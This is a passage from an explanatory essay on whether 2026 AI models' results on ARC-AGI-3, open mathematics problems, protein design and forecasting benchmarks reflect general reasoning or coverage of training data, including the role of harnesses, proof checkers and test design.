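A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people. Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the last counts for a third of the score and the first for a fifteenth, so a model that fails only the last level can score at most 67%.

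In April 2026 the foundation changed the scoring in two ways. It redefined the human number h, which had been the second-lowest action count for a level, as the median count among players who completed the level. It did this because in at least one game an early choice could rule out the shortest route, which let a lucky player set the standard. It also raised the highest possible score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient player could make up for a poor score on one level. The foundation estimates that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The median excludes people who gave up on a level, so the "median person" in these results is the median successful player.

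### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The four leading models that the foundation tested in March 2026 all scored 0.5% or less under both the old and new scoring. The table shows selected results since then on the semi-private games. The adapter is a harness that uses the model provider's own memory features.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
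| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of results that the foundation released on December 4. The leaderboard does not list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it shows the adapter score for the other recent models.

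Many recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. On its leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 10.1% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8%. Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are a poor guide to scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from different harnesses, the software used to run each model on the test.

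### What a model can remember between moves

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The official harness of July 2026 deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and any short notes in its replies. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from an incomplete record.

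OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products: one keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Since the model had not changed, its earlier score partly reflected the harness.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

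| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
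| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference to Astra's score, which was 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so compaction may account for much of the gain, but the foundation did not test the two features separately. The best run cost about $342 per game, compared with about $13 per game attempted for a human tester, before bonuses.

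News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness as GPT-5.6 Sol, still a very large increase within two months.

The standard harness treats all providers alike, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. But people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

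The foundation's main example is weaker evidence than it looks for its conclusion that specialized harnesses built around known games do not help with unknown ones. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for a small set of public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. Neither game is among the three that the foundation names as the researchers' targets, so the harness apparently did help with one new game. The game bp35 is also among the hardest for people, and only 2 of 14 players finished it.

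### The notes Astra wrote for itself

Under the standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in a fixed order. In another, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra in July, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as new behaviour for a model.

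When a third harness let it run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. In tu93 it began with a program that found routes through the maze. It then added one for combat and another that predicted the patrols' movements, and it used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly built a library for writing Brainfuck, but it had a full description of the language, while Astra had to discover each game's rules before it could put them into code.

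Nobody gave Astra a notation or a list of the relevant objects, so it did much of the work that Roitblat says people do in representing a problem. The designers still supplied a clean grid of coloured cells, which is much easier to describe in symbols than a street or a business.

Earlier models could do something similar when people built the procedure into the harness. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, records every frame and makes the model check each proposed rule against that record before making another move. In July, its developer reported a score of 99.9% on the public games, at a cost of $654. This score can't be compared with Astra's on the private games, because the public games are easier and developers can study them while they build.

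### Fewer moves than the median player

At its maximum reasoning effort and with OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person, and that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. It now reports that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

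This is strong evidence that models can solve unfamiliar tasks without trying huge numbers of possibilities. That kind of search had been the best method a year earlier. The top two entries in a 2025 preview contest both explored as many actions as they could, and the winner scored 12.58%.

The comparison with people is weakened by two things: the measure counts actions but not the thinking between them, and the testers had a reason to act quickly. They earned money for each game they solved in a limited time, so it often made sense for them to try something and see what happened. A model could instead write a long analysis before each action. Astra's low action counts may therefore reflect more thought per action as well as faster learning.

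The scale also leaves out everything the model learned before the game began. Under Chollet's definition, a system is less intelligent if it needs vast preparation, but the number of actions measures only how much experience of the new game a player needs.

### Whether training on similar games explains the rise

The foundation suspects that leading models were trained, by accident or by design, on puzzles like those in its earlier tests. A laboratory can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the ARC style, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that even a private one would closely resemble something in training. The foundation's published evidence is thin, consisting of Gemini 3's unprompted use of the ARC colour code.

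Laboratories could do the same with games. The 25 public games show the format, the foundation has released 342 human playthroughs, and software can check whether a player has won. OpenAI does not publish what Astra trained on, so outsiders cannot rule out that it was trained this way. Such training could explain why scores rose so quickly, but so could a general improvement in reasoning, since leading models' scores on hard sudoku also rose sharply over the same months.

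Leaked games could also explain high scores. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the semi-private games to the provider's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they could end up in training data. OpenAI's servers had received these games during tests of at least three earlier models. There is no sign that OpenAI used them, and the contest suggests that high scores do not depend on leaks. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that the winning programs can run offline, so no provider needs to see the contest games. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the same team led in the middle of the year with an open model of 27 billion parameters that treated each game as a programming problem. The team found that giving the model hand-made tools lowered its score. But contestants could prepare for this kind of game, so their results do not show what a model could do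 without preparation.

The designers checked that their games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Researchers rarely set a measure of similarity in advance, as the designers did here, but this one is lenient. If each solution took 100 lines and they shared 80 lines, a joint program would need 120 lines, only 40% less than the 200 lines of the separate solutions, and both games would pass. The check also compares the games only with each other, not with a model's training data.

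OpenAI points to successes in other games. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Neither game is a clean test of how the model handles unfamiliar problems, because people have written a great deal about FireRed, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel.

Even if Astra did train on thousands of generated games, it would still have had to work out the rules and goal of each private game by playing it, and it did so in fewer moves than most players who succeeded. A model that learned from other games how to explore, guess the rules and test the guess would have a method that carries over to new ones, as the general-method account predicts. The coverage account could explain the result only by treating all small grid games as closely similar problems. It needs a much stricter standard of similarity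 to explain why the DataAlchemy models failed on a new pair of familiar operations. The method might still be useless outside such games, and ARC-AGI-3 cannot test that.

### Games with fixed rules and a definite end

The foundation says that Astra made meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call it AGI, citing the test's narrow format as one reason. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the game has a definite winning state. In Simon's terms, these are well-structured problems whose structure the player has to discover, unlike protecting Venice from the sea, which has no winning state to find.

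*ARC-AGI-3* had already described the gap between AI and people as one that keeps changing and would require new tests. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a player to invent new ideas instead of discovering rules a designer has hidden.

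## Problems whose answers nobody knew

The designer of an ARC-AGI-3 game knows its rules and how to win, but nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics. Nobody knows the outcome of a future event either, such as an experiment that has not been run. A model that solves an open problem or predicts an event therefore cannot have recalled the answer from its training data, though it may have recalled a method for finding it.

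### What an open problem rules out

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a range of cases between recall and discovery. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Further along, it applies or recombines known techniques, which is also how people do much of their research. Solving even a famous problem may take only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. Experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

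Some problems are listed as open only because nobody has noticed that they were already solved. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). By Liu's count, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four problems on its own out of 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia is often credited with 13 results, but that figure includes solutions found in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

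A solution may also exist in someone's private notes. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and an academic then suggested that its model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Agents solve far more problems when they can find a published answer. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven agents on 40 problems that had been open until 2026 and have since been solved. Without web access, the best agent solved seven and the worst solved none. With web access, the best solved 27, nearly always by fetching the published solution. No agent solved any of ten further problems, still listed as open, without finding a solution online. The low scores without web access don't show the most these agents could solve, because the agents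 had a limited budget and often gave up before using it all.

### Three problems solved in 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game consists of variables and rules that link them in pairs. Under each rule, choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. You can easily tell whether all the rules can hold at once by trying values for one variable and following the consequences. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can hold from games in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard.

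In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, giving her first reactions to the proof. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The proof follows a familiar general plan, in which a code spreads one value over many bits so that a test can detect inconsistent answers by reading only a few of them. Researchers already had a "long code" and a "short code" for this purpose, but she recognized neither in the proof. She also found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. The proof has a Lean certificate, so its validity does not depend on the writing.

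The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another while preserving sums and multiples. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every operator that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor has an invariant subspace in Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting. The zero vector alone and the whole space do not count. The operator that moves every entry of an infinite list one place to the right and puts 0 first leaves no line in place, but it turns lists that begin with 0 into lists that begin with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

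On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, and their work would have been in the model's training data. The new result was an example in Hilbert space, which mathematicians had sought for decades.

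GPT-6 Astra settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. Take a set of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, and let N be the largest number in it. The powers of 2 have this property, and for 1, 2, 4 and 8 the largest number is 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 does slightly better, with a largest number of 7. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known sets had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists:

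for every ε > 0, there are sets with N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ

The proof builds a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero and turns them into sets of numbers. Bloom, who runs the website listing Erdős's problems, later recast the argument using lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

These three were among many open problems resolved around the same time. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The ranking measures fame rather than difficulty, but people are unlikely to have simply neglected such famous problems.

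The count does not support the explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by trying many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372, though the two counts probably overlap. Some counterexamples also require much more than search. Erdős's conjecture, for example, concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single set could refute it.

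### Whether the models had a pattern to follow

Roitblat claims that a model needs a suitable pattern in its training text. How much these results weaken that claim depends on what counts as a pattern. If a pattern is a solved problem close enough to paraphrase, the Unique Games proof is strong evidence against the claim, because an expert on the problem did not recognize the code at the centre of the proof. If a pattern is any technique that a proof builds on, the claim may still be true, but then human mathematicians need patterns too, and the claim can no longer be used to predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

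In a more controlled test, AI systems produced both close imitation and new arguments. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, giving the systems no human help, and about 30 experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed minor revisions at most.

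The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one. Several solutions reused his terms and labels without citing him. But on three other problems, systems produced arguments that differed from the human ones. One of these, a new approach to a problem about random processes, impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The coverage account predicts the link between resemblance and success, but the new arguments are hard to explain as paraphrase.

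Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks models patch together things they have seen and fail when they run out of them. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he cites his own test, in which models did worse as problems of the same type became more complex. A general method that makes occasional errors can also do worse on more complex problems, so this result alone does not show that models are patching. Like Marcus, Zenil points out that the systems solving old mathematical problems also use symbolic software. But Lean, one such program, can only reject a faulty argument, so something else has to propose the correct one.

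### How a checker makes an unreliable solver reliable

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A proof checker can find the successful attempt among the failures, so the model and checker together are reliable even though the model alone is not. About five of the 500 attempts would be correct, so without a checker, a user who picked one at random would be right only about 1% of the time.

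The checker has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempted proofs are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. It would accept 99 wrong proofs, so about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Lean avoids this by checking every logical step. Language models that review ordinary written proofs are less dependable. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three leading AI systems found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a checking agent that he presents as one of his group's systems, found one.

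Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the original question. In late November, people used their AI agents to submit solutions to the website Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 problems solved within days. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean.

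Other checkers work only for certain kinds of answer. Each of Epoch AI's *open problems* has a specially written program that can test a proposed solution, such as a matrix with certain properties. Most research mathematics calls for a general proof, which such a program cannot check. Adamczewski and Bloom report that even among these open problems, two had to be removed in July because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.

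### Failed attempts

Announced successes do not show how often models succeed, because companies seldom publish their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose in advance 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

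They then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. It solved five conjectures in all.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (different sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. Its six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, so it was not depending on one lucky idea. The 172 failed attempts are harder to interpret, because even with a 1% chance of success on each, Astra would fail all of them about 18% of the time. The results therefore don't show which unsolved problems Astra will never solve and which it would probably solve in 500 attempts. At $300 each, 500 attempts would cost up to $150,000 per problem.

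OpenAI has disclosed less about its October release. Its internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results, a rate of about 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. That data would show whether those problems were less familiar or simply harder.

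The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting only successful attempts. If each failed attempt used the same amount, the total would be about 32 hours per result, which is still small for an open problem.

Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Liu says OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, but a mistake does not always invalidate a paper's main result. Hindustan Times counted 127 problems with formal proofs, or 34%, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% four days after the release. The results without formal proofs are weaker evidence of what the model can do until someone has checked them.

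### Human guidance

OpenAI says that nearly all the October papers came from one prompt to one agent. Its proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip was an exception. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes part of the standard prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". This instruction contains no mathematics, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that such claims remain unverified until others can run the model. The experiments by Adamczewski and Bloom and by Abouzaid and colleagues are better evidence of independent work, because outsiders controlled the conditions.

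People contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Levent Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. He singles out Claude's suggestion to chain together about √X operations called theta lifts to handle a weighted count of the primes up to X. The proof is based on an earlier argument by Stepanov, which solved a related problem but depended on a tool that is hard to find for whole numbers.

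By this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied steps he had not foreseen. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

People can also help by designing the harness a model runs in. In one of Liu's examples, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, but GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes with Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes proofs and another criticizes them. Rethlas adds a procedure for catching errors but no knowledge of the particular problem. Liu selected his examples to illustrate the systems, so they do not show how often such a harness helps.

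### Proteins that a laboratory can test

Laboratory experiments can also check answers, though more slowly and less certainly than Lean. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

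If each protein design had an independent 11% chance of binding to its target, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The real chance will vary by target, and a protein that binds is still far from a working drug.

GPT-6.2 could not have looked up the new proteins, but their novelty is hard to measure. Biologists have published a great deal about how proteins bind, and specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Testing designs from those models alone against the same targets would help separate their contribution from GPT-6.2's.

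### Forecasts that nobody can check in advance

A forecaster has to answer before the outcome is known, so no checker can pick the best of 500 attempts. Forecasting therefore tests whether a model can answer unseen questions well without a way to discard bad answers.

The best AI systems have caught up with professional forecasters on general questions about the future. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared teams of ten professionals and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that. The events were new, though many forecasting questions resemble earlier ones. For example, a forecaster who knows how often governments miss deadlines can make a reasonable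 estimate for the next deadline.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It introduces CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. Models have to predict whether an advance will happen by a certain date, choose which of four methods will achieve it, describe how they would achieve it, and predict when the result will appear. The table covers advances made after each model's knowledge cutoff.

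| Model | Whether it will happen | Which method | Own proposal (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

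Random guessing would score 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the choice of method. GPT-5.4 could usually recognize the method that later worked, but could not tell whether a described advance would happen. Its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method researchers used. A different proposal might also have worked, so this score measures how well the model predicted researchers' choices more than its scientific skill.

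The yes/no results are weaker evidence about forecasting than they appear. GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3% even on advances that predate its cutoff and that its training data may have described. Part of the difficulty probably comes from the questions, because many "no" questions are altered versions of a real finding. In one pair, the real finding was that certain drugs strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening some side effects. In the altered version, the drugs did not strengthen it. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. Answering such questions requires predicting the details of one experiment, which is much harder than judging whether a field will make progress.

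The selection of advances also partly explains why the predicted dates were too late. The set contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. A model might reasonably predict that, of ten similar advances, some will arrive in 2025 and others in 2028. Only the early ones can enter the test, so the model's predictions will look too late on average. Wu and colleagues point out that always guessing the average date would have scored far better than any model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

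They also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background information. People answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%. On the choice of method, people scored 67.0% and GPT-4o 40.0%. The human scores show that the outcomes are partly predictable, although some participants may have half-remembered outcomes they had read about. The comparison does not show that people outperform current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was among the weaker models on the full test.

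The two forecasting studies conflict less than they appear to. CUSP tested models no newer than GPT-5.4, scored each one separately, and asked about narrow findings. Metaculus used systems from the summer of 2026, combined the forecasts of ten bots, and asked about broader events. Any of these differences could explain the gap in results, and no experiment has tested them separately. If the type of question matters most, the results support the coverage account, since broad events have more precedents than the outcome of a particular experiment. If the newer models would also do well on CUSP, the results support that account much less.

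Making several forecasts can still help, because averaging them cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not cancel an error that all the forecasts share. If every model places a discovery a year too late, the average of 500 forecasts will also be a year late. Repeated attempts at a proof help in a different way, because Lean can check each attempt and identify a single correct proof among 500.

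## What would show which method produced an answer

A proof checker such as Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not whether the model recalled something similar or worked the proof out afresh. Test scores have the same limitation. The coverage account and the general-method account are both consistent with correct answers but differ on how the model arrives at them.

### A machine with stored replies

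The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers start with every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite number. They keep only the sequences in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When a judge types sentence A, the machine picks a random stored sequence that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a sequence that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

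The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of beforehand. Block compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliant games are no evidence of the player's own ability.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only some processes, such as looking up stored replies, and does not require the process to be human. He imagines Martians who trade with people and write for their journals but whose minds work quite differently, and says that denying them intelligence would be chauvinism.

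Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. Even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model therefore cannot hold open-ended conversations by looking up stored replies, but it could store the answers to a published test.

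*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour is that a machine with an hour's worth of sequences cannot reply in the second hour. Block points out that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length, but a judge who chose the length after they had finished would still expose the machine. Testers can similarly set language models problems that the developers could not have prepared for.

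### People who label the puzzles in advance

Roitblat applies Block's argument to ARC puzzles. In his scenario, a program generates all the grid patterns that fit the basic ideas about objects, number and space on which the puzzles are built. People label each pattern with the transformations it could demonstrate, another program applies those transformations, and people check the results. A model trained on the labels could pass the test by reproducing what people had already decided.

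People could not label every possible grid, because even a five-by-five grid in ten colours can be filled in 10²⁵ ways. They would have to label types of pattern instead, and the model would have to recognize the type in a grid it had never seen. That would take some generalization, though much less than discovering the rule.

Roitblat gives a simpler example from a test of common sense. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A model could choose correctly because it understands why councils refuse permits, or because it has learned only that "feared" tends to go with officials and "advocated" with demonstrators.

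Roitblat identifies the mistake as a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. The argument is that a model with general intelligence will pass the test, so a model that passes has general intelligence. The conclusion does not follow, because something else may have let the model pass. He compares this to trying to tell who took the cookies from an empty cookie jar.

### From proof to evidence

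The inference is invalid as a deduction, but an empty jar can still be evidence. It points towards the child with crumbs on her sleeve, because crumbs are likelier if she took the cookies than if she did not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | general method) / P(result | coverage)

Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two accounts. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show why some tests are much more informative than others.

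| Result | Probability if general method | Probability if coverage | Belief in general method afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a published test | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Fails a published test | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Passes a matched new test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Fails a matched new test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

Passing the published test provides almost no evidence about which method a model used, because a model that had only been trained on similar problems would probably pass too. It would take 18 independent passes on published tests to match the evidence from one pass on the new test. In practice the passes would not be independent, since a model trained on one published test was probably trained on the others.

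The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gave the general-method account a 10% chance would raise that to 47% if the model passed the new test. The sceptic and the believer would still disagree, but by less than before.

Doubts about the test weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the new test leaked into the training data, and that a model relying on coverage would pass a leaked test with probability 0.8. The model's overall chance of passing rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and a pass raises the belief that it doesn't rely on coverage from 50% to only 71%. If a supporter of the coverage account decides only after a pass that the training data must have contained a similar problem, they are in effect changing the original 0.1 to 0.8, which returns the belief to 50%.

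### What makes a test discriminating

Any other explanation for a result brings the two probabilities closer together. Each feature in the table removes one such explanation.

| Feature of the test | Explanation it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new versions of equal difficulty | The new problems were harder | *EsoLang-Bench* used the same 80 problems in Python and in rare languages |
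| Known training data | The model had seen similar problems | The DataAlchemy researchers generated everything their models trained on |
| Undisclosed changes | The developer or the prompt had prepared the model | AGNI made a working plan fail without warning the agent |
| Repeated runs | The result was good or bad luck | *SWE Atlas* gave agents three attempts at each task |
| Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer | A faulty method happened to give the right answer | Zhang and colleagues required every arithmetic step to be correct |
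| A record of human help | People did the difficult part | Goh and colleagues had refined the model's prompt at length |
| Human results on the same problems | The problems were unclear or impossible | ARC-AGI-3 kept only games that at least two people had finished |

Equal difficulty is the hardest of these to arrange. Brainfuck, for example, is harder for anyone to write than Python. One solution is to invent two languages, A and B, and train one model on A and another on B. Each language is then familiar to one model and new to the other.

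Suppose the first model scores 90% in A and 50% in B, and the second scores 70% in both. The models average 80% in their familiar languages and 60% in their new ones, so familiarity adds 20 points. They also average 80% in A and 60% in B, so B is 20 points harder. These two effects couldn't be separated using only one model's results.

Changing a problem without telling the model can reveal a method that ordinary problems would not. Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes models that gave good directions through New York City until researchers added detours to the map. A model that has learned which turns usually follow one another, rather than how the streets connect, may be unable to find a way around a closed road.

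### One rule and ten inputs

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models that solve a puzzle have found its rule. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new ARC-style tasks. Each task gives the model three examples of a rule and ten new grids to apply it to, while most such tests use only a few new grids. A model that has understood the rule should get all ten right.

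The best of eight open models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks, but all ten in only 23%. If every grid had been equally hard and the results independent, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks. So it seems to have found a reliable rule for some tasks and, for most of the others, a method that worked only some of the time. In 69% of tasks, every grid was solved by at least one model, so the 23% figure does not mean the other tasks were impossible.

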